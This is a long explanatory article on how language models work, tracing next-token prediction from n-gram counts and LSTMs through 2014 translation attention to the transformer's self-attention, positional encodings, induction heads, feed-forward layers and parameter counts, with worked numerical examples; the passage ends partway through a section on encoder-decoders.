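# The Transformer and the Scaling of Language Models to Trillions of Words

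## Predicting the next word, and how it was done before the transformer

The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Almost every large language model now uses it, including the models behind chat assistants and coding agents. Its central operation, attention, lets each position in a text draw information directly from other positions. The design suits hardware that does many calculations at once, so developers could train it on far more text than earlier networks. Training sets have grown from millions of pairs of translated sentences to more than 30 trillion words and pieces of words. Most of this training consists of predicting what comes next in a text. Programs did this long before 2017, and their faults explain much of the transformer's design.

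A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. A good model gives a high probability to "blue", "green" or "clear" and almost none to "refrigerator". To produce text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Even a table of word counts can be a language model, because the definition doesn't require a neural network or the ability to hold a conversation.

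### Tokens, embeddings and parameters

Current models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can use. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, notes that a vocabulary is generally much smaller than the number of valid words in the language. Systems that used whole words therefore had to replace every word outside the vocabulary with a marker for "unknown". Tokens smaller than words avoid this problem, because a program can spell any rare name from fragments or, if necessary, single letters. As a result, English text has more tokens than words.

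A network calculates with numbers, so it represents each token by an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers (a vector) that it looks up in a table. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. The differences between vectors can also carry meaning. In a well-known example, which Hanada (2026) gives in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, the vector for "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" is close to the vector for "king". Similarly, "France" minus "Paris" plus "Rome" is close to "Italy".

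The numbers in the embedding table are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A table of 30,000 tokens with 620 numbers each holds 18.6 million parameters, and the rest of the network adds more. Parameters stay fixed after training, while activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, change with every text.

### Loss and perplexity

If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.25 and "blue" is the next token in the text, the model's loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, which is 1.39 nats. With base-2 logarithms, the same loss is 2 bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61 nats. The loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, so it makes no difference how the model spread the remaining 75 percent among other tokens.

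A model's loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, and perplexity is the number e raised to that average. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. Because the loss is an average, it doesn't show whether a few tokens were predicted very badly. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61. The average is 2.23 and the perplexity is 9.3, with most of the loss coming from the last token.

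These figures are meaningful only on text that was not in the model's training data, since a model can score very well on passages it has memorized. Jurafsky and Martin add that two perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, and that a lower perplexity usually goes with better results on practical tasks but does not guarantee them. Even an ideal predictor would be left with some uncertainty about the next word. In information theory, this remaining uncertainty is called the entropy of the text, and no model's average loss over enough text can fall below it.

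### How training changes the parameters

Before training, the parameters are mostly random and the model gives every token roughly equal probability. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the loss is then about 10.3 nats. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which Hanada compares to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it.

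In the real calculation, the height of the landscape is the loss, and each parameter is a direction in which the ball can move. Backpropagation works backward through the network to compute how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The training program then moves each parameter a small distance against its slope. If the slope is 2 and the step size (the learning rate) is 0.01, the parameter goes down by 0.02. The program repeats this many thousands of times, using a small random batch of text each time, because computing the gradient over the whole collection for every step would take too much computation. Gradient descent is guaranteed only to find a point lower than its immediate neighborhood, which may not be the lowest point overall.

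The method compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. This makes it possible to train on very large bodies of text.

Researchers measure the arithmetic used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 table takes a million multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about 2 million FLOPs. The total for a training run is called its compute. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures a chip's speed.

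Jiang's *Introduction to Large Language Models* (2026) divides the building of a large language model into pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining is next-token prediction on a large body of text, and it accounts for the trillions of tokens. The pretrained model continues documents, so if given a question, it may well produce more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training is a broader term than fine-tuning and covers all training after pretraining, whether on examples of good answers, people's ratings of answers, or tasks whose results a program can check. It adjusts the same parameters and turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent.

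### Why counting word sequences fails

The simplest way to predict the next word is to count. A program can find every occurrence of "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" in a large collection of text and calculate how often "blue" comes next. Jurafsky and Martin explain that even the entire web is too small a collection for this method, because people constantly write new sentences. Most long sequences never recur, and counting can't predict what follows a sequence that isn't in the collection.

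The n-gram model gets around this by ignoring most of the context. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and a 3-gram model predicts each word from only the two before it. Jurafsky and Martin trained three such models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million other words from the newspaper. The perplexity was 962 for a model that used only the overall frequency of each word, 170 with one word of context and 109 with two. In nats per word, that is 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69.

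Context helps, but as sequences get longer, the text soon contains too few examples of each to count. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them different. That vocabulary allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, or roughly 800 billion for every word Shakespeare wrote. After "It cannot be", a 4-gram model of Shakespeare has only six possible continuations, and one of the sentences it generated, "It cannot be but so", is copied directly from *King John*.

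Smoothing takes a little probability from sequences that occurred in the training text and gives it to those that did not, because a single zero would make the loss infinite. Backoff uses a shorter context when the longer one has no count. More text also helps, and infini-gram, a 2024 project, can look up sequences of any length in 5 trillion tokens. None of this fixes the two faults that Jurafsky and Martin consider basic. The number of parameters grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and the counts for one word have no bearing on any other word. Seeing "the cat slept" a thousand times does not raise the probability of "the kitten slept". In a network with embeddings it does, because "cat" and "kitten" have similar vectors and so lead to similar predictions.

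### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network has no fixed window of two or three words. It carries a list of numbers forward through the text, the hidden state, and updates it once for each token. The simplest version, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write it, takes two lines:

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W eₜ)

prediction = softmax(V hₜ)

Here eₜ is the embedding of the current token, hₜ₋₁ is the old state, hₜ is the new one, and U, W and V are tables of parameters. One test case, from Jurafsky and Martin, is the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full". The state starts as a row of zeros. The network looks up the embedding of "The", multiplies it by W, multiplies the old state by U, and adds the two results. It then applies the nonlinear function g to each number, typically squeezing it into a limited range, to produce the new state. Multiplying that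 state by V gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 percent. The network then repeats the procedure for "flights", using the same three tables and the state computed after "The".

The number of parameters no longer depends on the length of the context, and in principle the state can hold information from every earlier word. To give "were" a high probability in the test sentence, the state must still encode a plural subject after "canceling", even though the singular "airline" comes in between. Simple recurrent networks are bad at this, partly because the same few numbers must both support the current prediction and store whatever later predictions will need.

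Another reason is that training has to pass the gradient back through every step between "flights" and "were" to learn the link between them, and each step multiplies the gradient by a further factor. If the factor is 0.5, about a thousandth of the gradient is left after ten steps. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Factors above 1 cause the opposite problem, an exploding gradient. Hanada puts the usable memory of a simple recurrent network at about ten steps.

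The standard solution was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It has a second list of numbers, the cell state, for storage. Gates control what enters and leaves the cell state. Each gate is a list of values between 0 and 1, computed from the current token and the previous hidden state, and the network multiplies another list by it, number by number. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, keeping some entries almost intact and erasing others. The add gate, also called the input gate, controls how much new information is added to the result. The output gate selects which parts of the cell state go into the hidden state and so affect the current prediction.

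The LSTM's design helps training because only the forget gate scales the old value between one cell state and the next. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 37 percent of the signal survives a hundred steps, compared with almost none at 0.9. An LSTM could in principle keep an entry for "the subject is plural" nearly unchanged until the verb arrives, while overwriting other entries. Hanada credits a well-trained LSTM with a memory of several hundred steps.

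Two weaknesses remained. First, the memory has a fixed size, so the network must use the same thousand or so numbers to store a sentence or a whole chapter, and new material eventually displaces old. Second, the network is slow because each state depends on the one before, so it has to process a text one token at a time, even in training, when the entire text is available from the start.

### Attention in a translation network, 2014

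The fixed-size memory caused problems in machine translation. The neural systems of the time used two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and passed its final state to a decoder, which wrote the translation word by word. The decoder was in effect a language model with one extra input, a single vector that had to contain everything about the source sentence, however long it was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was the bottleneck. Earlier work had found that translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer.

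Their solution was to keep the encoder's state for every source word instead of only the last one. They ran one recurrent network forward over the sentence and another backward, and joined the two states at each word, which gave a vector describing that word in its surroundings. The decoder then looks back at these vectors before it writes each word. A small network compares the decoder's current state with each source vector and produces a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the source vectors is the context vector, which the decoder uses together with its own state and the word it wrote last. If hⱼ is the vector for source word j and αᵢⱼ is its weight when the decoder writes word i, then

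cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The subscript i matters because it indicates that the model computes a new context vector for every word of the translation. Gradient descent adjusts the scoring network's parameters along with the rest of the model's, without being given information about which words in the original correspond to which words in the translation.

Li traces the idea to word alignment, a separate step in which older statistical systems matched source words with their translations. Attention is a softer form of alignment because it can spread weight over several words. When the network translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man" to produce "l'". It needed both words because the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows. When it translated "European Economic Area", it put weight first on "Area", to produce "zone", then on "Economic", and then on "European".

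Bahdanau and colleagues compared this network with a plain encoder and decoder on translation from English to French. Each trained for about five days on the same 348 million words. On BLEU, a scale up to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, the plain network scored 17.82 and the one with attention 26.75. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the plain network, which had trained on sentences of up to 50. The plain network's scores fell steeply on long sentences, while those of the best attention models held steady at 50 words and beyond. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the network with attention correctly translated "based on his status as a health care worker", which the plain network turned into the French for "based on his state of health".

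The attention network also had the second, backward encoder, so attention may not account for all nine points. But the steadiness on long sentences is what one would expect if the single vector had been the problem. The best conventional system, Moses, still scored higher over the whole test set, with 33.30 against 28.45 for an attention model with longer training. On sentences without unknown words, the attention model scored higher, 36.15 to 35.63. A good part of the gap therefore came from the 30,000-word vocabulary, a limitation unrelated to attention that word pieces later removed.

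Attention let the network's memory of the source sentence grow with the sentence's length. It did not make processing faster, because the encoder and decoder were still recurrent and took one word at a time. It also added computation, since the network has to compute a weight for every pair of source and target words, or 1,600 weights for two sentences of 40 words. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this acceptable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but saw that it might be a limitation for other tasks. Three years later, the transformer kept attention, including the computation for every pair of words, but dropped recurrence.

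## Attention: how one position in a text draws on the others

The 2014 translation network used attention to connect two texts but still relied on recurrent networks to process them. The transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), has no recurrent networks and also applies attention within a single text. In this self-attention, each position takes a weighted average of information from positions in the same text. In one step, the position of "it" can draw on the noun that "it" stands for, however far back the noun is. An LSTM has to carry information about the noun through every word in between.

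### Queries, keys and values

Each token enters an attention operation as a vector. In the first layer this is its embedding, and in later layers it is the output of the layer below. The network multiplies the vector by three tables of parameters to produce a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. For each position, it compares the query with the keys of all positions to compute a weight for each one, then uses these weights to average the values. Training sets the three tables along with the network's other parameters.

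Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables containing the queries, keys and values, with one row for each token. Kᵀ is K with its rows turned into columns, so QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and it is large when long vectors point in similar directions. dₖ is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and multiplying by V gives each token its weighted average of the values. A text of n tokens needs n × n scores.

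### An example with three tokens

Take the text "the cat slept", with two-dimensional vectors made up for the purpose:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 10) |
| slept | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (10, 10) |

The query of "slept" is (1, 2). Its dot product with the key of "the" is 1×1 + 2×0 = 1. With the key of "cat" it is 1×0 + 2×2 = 4, and with the key of "slept" it is 1×1 + 2×1 = 3. Since dₖ is 2, the network divides these scores by √2, or about 1.41, and gets 0.71, 2.83 and 2.12. Raising e to those powers gives 2.03, 16.92 and 8.34, which add up to 27.29. Dividing each number by the total gives weights of 0.07 for "the", 0.62 for "cat" and 0.31 for "slept".

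The output is 0.07 × (10, 0) + 0.62 × (0, 10) + 0.31 × (10, 10), or about (3.8, 9.3). The value of "cat" contributes most. In a trained network, the same arithmetic can bring information about a subject to the position of its verb.

### Why the formula contains √dₖ

Dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Vaswani and colleagues show that their typical size grows as the square root of the vectors' length, dₖ, if the entries of the query and key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two such entries also has mean 0 and variance 1. A dot product is the sum of dₖ of these products, and the variances of independent numbers add up, so its variance is dₖ. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is √dₖ. Dividing the dot product by √dₖ brings the standard deviation back to 1 for vectors of any length.

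The queries and keys in the 2017 model had 64 entries, which makes the typical score 8. Softmax turns scores of 8 and 0 into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. After division by 8, the scores are 1 and 0 and the weights 0.73 and 0.27. Extreme weights are a problem in training because softmax is almost flat there. Without scaling, a small change in a score changes the weight by only about 0.0003 times as much, compared with 0.2 times after scaling, so hardly any gradient reaches the parameters that produce the scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done worse than the 2014 scoring method on long vectors in earlier experiments. The typical score of 8 assumes independent entries, which fits a network at the start of training better than a trained one, in which some queries and keys match closely.

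### The causal mask

During training, the network predicts the next token at every position at once. Without a causal mask, the position of "cat" could draw on "slept", the token it has to predict. The mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those positions get no weight, and the other weights still add up to 1.

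In the example, the query of "cat" has dot products of 2, 0 and 2 with the keys of "the", "cat" and "slept". Without the mask, the weights would be 0.446, 0.108 and 0.446. With the mask, they are 0.80, 0.20 and 0. As the first word, "the" can use only its own value. The 2017 translation model had this mask in its decoder but not in its encoder, where each position could use the full source sentence.

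### Several heads

One softmax produces one set of weights for each position. If a verb's position draws on both the subject and the object, a single average blends the two. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own tables of parameters for computing queries, keys and values. Every token had a vector of 512 numbers, and each head worked with vectors of 64. The network joined the eight outputs end to end into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplied it by another table of parameters. The total computation was about the same as for a single head working with vectors of 512 numbers.

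Using several heads instead of one improved translation modestly. On an English-to-German test set, the model scored 24.9 BLEU with one head, 25.5 with four, 25.8 with eight or sixteen, and 25.4 with thirty-two. The score probably dropped at thirty-two because more heads mean shorter queries and keys. With eight heads, cutting the keys from 64 entries to 16 also lowered the score, to 25.1.

Some attention heads have recognizable functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Clark and colleagues found one BERT head that linked verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and another that linked pronouns to nouns ("her" to "lawyer"). Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most of these removals made little difference.

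### Word order

Attention compares vectors without regard to their positions. In "cats chase mice" and "chase cats mice", the last token has the same three keys and values available, so a single layer computes the same output for it in both. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) points out that the causal mask leaves some trace of the order. The token "chase" can draw on "cats" in the first text but not in the second, and a further layer could detect the difference. Most models nevertheless add explicit information about position.

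Vaswani and colleagues added a vector to each embedding, built from sines and cosines:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Here pos is the token's position, d is the length of the embedding, and i numbers the pairs of entries. Each pair works like a clock hand that turns at its own speed. For positions 0, 1 and 2, the fastest pair is (0, 1), (0.84, 0.54) and (0.91, −0.42), and it comes full circle about every 6.3 tokens. The slowest hands take close to 63,000 tokens. A shift of a given number of tokens turns each hand by a fixed angle, wherever the shift starts, and Vaswani and colleagues expected this to make relative positions easy to learn. Learned position vectors did almost as well (25.7 BLEU against 25.8 for the sines). The researchers preferred the sines because these might extend to texts longer than any in training.

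The usual scheme today is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. It adds nothing to the embedding. Each attention layer splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, leaving the values alone. Suppose a pair turns by one radian per token. A query at position 5 turns by 5 radians and a key at position 3 by 3 radians, so the angle between them changes by 2. At positions 105 and 103 it also changes by 2. If Rₛ is the rotation for position s, then

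(Rₛ q) · (Rₜ k) = q · (Rₜ₋ₛ k)

The score thus depends on the content of the two vectors and the distance between their positions, not on the absolute positions. As in the sinusoidal scheme, the pairs turn at different speeds, typically from one radian per token down to about one ten-thousandth of a radian.

Su and colleagues listed as an advantage that the link between tokens weakens with distance. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues doubt that this is why the method works. They showed that the link weakens when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, but not when they are random. They also proved that a suitable key can make the weight peak at any chosen distance. In Gemma 7B, an open Google model, they found heads that use the fastest rotations to give nearly all their weight to the previous token.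 Most of the model's heads rely on the slowest rotations, which barely change over ordinary distances, so these heads can match tokens by content.

Later experiments fit this account. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set the speeds by training and found that the slow ones moved further toward zero. The gain was small, since a model with 2.5 billion parameters and ordinary rotary encoding needed only 3.4 percent more compute to reach the same loss. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that rotating as few as 10 percent of the entries could match rotating all of them, while rotating none slowed training and could make the loss jump. Some large models still omit rotation in part of the network. Kimi K3, for example, has no position encoding in the layers that attend over the full text, according to *ConvPE* (2026).

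### Human attention, databases and the 2014 version

A transformer computes attention weights for all positions and heads, so one head can put most of its weight on a name while another uses the verb. Human attention is different in that concentrating on one thing can mean missing others. The transformer's formula also involves no effort or awareness. A head can't give every position zero weight, because its weights must add up to 1. Trained models often put much of the weight on the first few tokens regardless of their meaning, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

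The terms query, key and value come from databases, where a lookup returns only the records whose key matches the query, if any. Attention always returns a weighted average of all the available values, because softmax gives even a poor match a little weight. A slightly better match gets slightly more weight, so gradient descent can improve the matching in small steps, which it could not do if a match could only succeed or fail.

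In these terms, Bahdanau and colleagues' network took its queries from the decoder's state, and one vector for each source word served as both key and value. A small neural network computed the scores. The transformer instead uses dot products, which run much faster on hardware built for multiplying tables of numbers. Its decoder kept this kind of attention to the source sentence alongside self-attention.

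### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Highlighting the words that got the most attention weight may not show why a model produced its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on LSTMs with attention, in tasks such as deciding whether a movie review is positive. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. Neither held reliably. On a standard set of movie reviews, the correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the model put a large weight on "waste". When Jain and Wallace constructed weights that emphasized "was" instead, the model's score stayed at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative.

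Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these substitute weights came from outside the network, which had never been trained to produce them. An average review in the set has 179 tokens, and therefore 179 weights, but the model outputs a single number, so many combinations of weights will give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also saw no reason why an explanation had to be unique.

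Their experiments give the reply some support. They first trained models with equal weights on every word. On two news tasks this lowered the score by less than 0.01 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, so attention did little there and those tasks couldn't settle the question. Next they took the weights from a trained LSTM and built them into a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On hospital records, where the task was to detect diabetes, this network scored 0.753. It scored 0.699 when it learned its own weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to differ from the original ones while giving similar predictions. The LSTM's weights evidently carried information about which words mattered that a different network could use.

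Both sides have a point, because a weight gives the exact share of one value vector in one head's output, but not what that vector contains or what later layers do with the result. In an LSTM, the vector at "waste" also holds information from the surrounding words. When Jain and Wallace used a model whose vectors each represented a single word, the correlation on movie reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Deep transformers also mix tokens heavily, and *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions whether vectors in their later layers correspond to individual words.

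For this reason Kadem and Zheng separate plausible explanations, which look right to people, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made such a change in four transformers of up to 3.2 billion parameters by raising the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. This increased the attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions barely changed in GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models, gains and losses canceled out in a third model, and the larger Llama got slightly worse in preliminary runs. However, they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens and measured the effect on predictions at 40 to 90 tokens, so the result is weaker than it looks. Attention weights are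 a reasonable source of guesses about what a model does, but those guesses have to be checked by experiment.

### Induction heads

Researchers have done this kind of checking most thoroughly for induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, identified these heads using a sequence of random tokens that repeats. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely as the next output. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use grammar or meaning to predict the next one and has only the repetition to go on.

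One of their examples is the opening of *Harry Potter*, in which the name "Dursleys" appears several times. The model splits it into "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has already occurred once and the model has just processed "urs" for the second time. Two heads in different layers produce the prediction:

1. In a lower layer, a previous-token head at the first "leys" gives its weight to the position just before. The vector at "leys" now also contains the information that "urs" preceded it.
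2. In a higher layer, the query at the second "urs" matches keys that contain "preceded by urs". The first "leys" has such a key and gets most of the weight.
3. The value from that position raises the score of "leys" as the next token.

This takes two layers because the vector at the first "leys" initially contains nothing about "urs", as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The process also depends on word order, since the head in the lower layer must find the preceding position. Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma that do this. Unlike the counts in an n-gram model, an induction head works even on a name that the model first encounters in the current document.

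Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how well a model used context by how much lower its loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models with only one layer showed neither change.

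To test whether induction heads caused the jump, Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that each key mixed in some of the previous token's key. This does the lower head's job and makes induction possible in one layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. They also removed induction heads from small trained models, and in those made only of attention layers, almost all the benefit of the longer context disappeared. They did not run these tests on their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

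The heads can also make a model's predictions worse. After two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley", the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now gave "Dursley" a higher probability after "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might account for most of what large models learn from their context. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) narrowed this claim by testing 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on new cases of a task after ten worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, provided the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. The disagreement comes partly from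 the measure, since induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters when the test was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads earlier in training, so induction may be a step toward the more abstract mechanism.

Induction heads also depend on other parts of the model. In the eight small models of *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head impaired copying, but removing the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, did about as much damage or more. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that some induction heads copy whole words by meaning rather than single tokens, and that these heads also help translate single words. When the researchers removed the heads that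 copy token by token, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

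## The transformer: from tokens to a prediction

A transformer alternates between two operations. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, each with one attention step and one feed-forward step (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Its width, the length of the vector that represents each token, is 12,288.

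### One token's path through the network

Suppose the text is "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" and each word is one token. GPT-3 looks up the embedding of each word and adds a vector for its position. At first, the vector at the last position represents little more than the word "beautifully". By the top of the network, it has to contain enough information to predict "blue" or "clear". Each layer changes it in four steps:

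1. The layer copies the vector and normalizes the copy, which brings its entries into a standard range.
2. Ninety-six attention heads compute queries from the copy and average values from this and earlier positions, such as those of "water" and "Pond". The layer adds the result to the original vector.
3. The layer normalizes a copy of this new vector.
4. A feed-forward network processes the copy without using any other position. The layer adds the result to the vector.

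If x is the vector at one position, the layer computes

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + FeedForward(Norm(x))

The next layer does the same with its own parameters. After the last layer, the network normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by an output table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces 50,257 scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. Vaswani and colleagues used the same table for the embeddings and the output, so a token got a high score when the final vector pointed in a similar direction to its embedding. Some later models use separate tables.

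### Residual connections and normalization

The additions in steps 2 and 4 are residual connections. Because each step only adds to the vector, the original embedding stays in the sum along with every layer's contribution.

Residual connections make deep networks trainable. GPT-3 has 192 successive steps, and without residual connections the gradient would have to pass through all of them. If each step multiplied it by 0.9, less than two billionths would reach the bottom. Recurrent networks have the same vanishing gradient problem across words rather than layers. The slope of x + f(x) is 1 plus the slope of f, so with residual connections part of the gradient gets through undiminished. The LSTM's cell state does much the same along the length of a text.

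Normalization stops the numbers from growing or shrinking out of control as layers add to them. Layer normalization, used in the 2017 transformer, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Both (2, 4, 6, 8) and (20, 40, 60, 80) become (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Trained parameters then rescale each entry. Vaswani and colleagues normalized the sum after each addition. GPT-3 instead normalizes the input to each step and not the sum, which usually makes deep networks more stable in training.

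### What the feed-forward layers do

The feed-forward network of 2017 has two tables of parameters, W₁ and W₂, and two lists, b₁ and b₂:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In GPT-3, the first table expands the vector from 12,288 numbers to 49,152, and the second reduces it back to 12,288. Between these two multiplications, the 2017 formula replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function there, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the extra width would be useless.

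For example, if the vector is (1, 2), an inner unit with input weights (1, 1) computes a dot product of 3. Another with input weights (1, −1) computes −1, which becomes 0. If the first unit's output weights are (0, 0.5), it contributes 3 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 1.5), while the second contributes nothing. After the residual addition, the vector is (1, 2) + (0, 1.5) = (1, 3.5).

Each unit thus detects a pattern and adds something when the pattern is present. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call a unit's input weights its key and its output weights its value. These keys and values are parameters that stay fixed after training, whereas attention computes its keys and values from the current text.

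Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 units in a 16-layer model and found the 25 passages that activated each unit most strongly. Graduate students who read the passages recognized at least one pattern for every unit, though a pattern had to occur in only three of the 25 passages to count. In the lower layers, most patterns concerned wording, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, more concerned topics, such as television shows.

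The evidence on what the units add is weaker. For each unit, the token its value favored most was compared with the actual next token in the passage that activated the unit most strongly. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5 percent of the time, far above chance (0.0004 percent), but in the lower layers they almost never matched. Units also work in combination, so a feed-forward layer is not a list of facts with one unit for each. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's units, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer as a whole favored a token that none of its units favored individually.

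### Generating text

One pass through the network gives probabilities for the next token only, so a program writes longer texts by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the network again. It can pick the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities, and it stops when it picks a special token that marks the end.

Random choice is one reason the same question can get different answers. If the program chooses "blue", the next pass covers nine tokens instead of eight. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes through all 96 layers. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the program usually stores them in a key-value cache. The basic loop never deletes a token, so a wrong word stays in the context and influences everything after it, and the model can correct it only by writing more.

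### Counting the parameters

Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are in tables whose size depends on its width, d. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models*, a 2021 paper, adds them up for one layer:

- The tables for queries, keys and values have d² parameters each, counting all heads together, or 3d² in total.
- The table that combines the heads' outputs has d².
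- The feed-forward network expands the vector to 4d numbers and reduces it again, which takes two tables of 4d² each, or 8d².

That makes 12d² for each layer. For a model with L layers, the number of parameters is

N ≈ 12 × L × d²

GPT-3's width squared is about 151 million, so each layer has 1.81 billion parameters and the 96 layers together have 173.9 billion. About 116 billion of these are in the feed-forward layers and 58 billion are in attention. The embedding table adds another 0.6 billion, which brings the total close to the published 175 billion.

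The formula leaves out embeddings, which make up a large share of the parameters in small models. For the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 12 layers and a width of 768, the formula gives 85 million parameters. The published figure is 125 million, and the token and position embeddings account for the difference. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) left embeddings out of their definition of model size because the relationship between size and loss was much cleaner without them. They also found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

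Newer designs depart from the formula. One model in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) has 18 layers and a width of 1,536. The formula predicts 510 million parameters, but the model has 616 million, not counting embeddings. Its attention tables are smaller because several heads share keys and values, but its feed-forward layers have three tables instead of two.

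### Encoder-decoders, encoders and decoders

The 2017 transformer was an encoder-decoder for translation, with six layers in each half. Only the decoder had a causal mask, and each of its layers also attended to the encoder's output.

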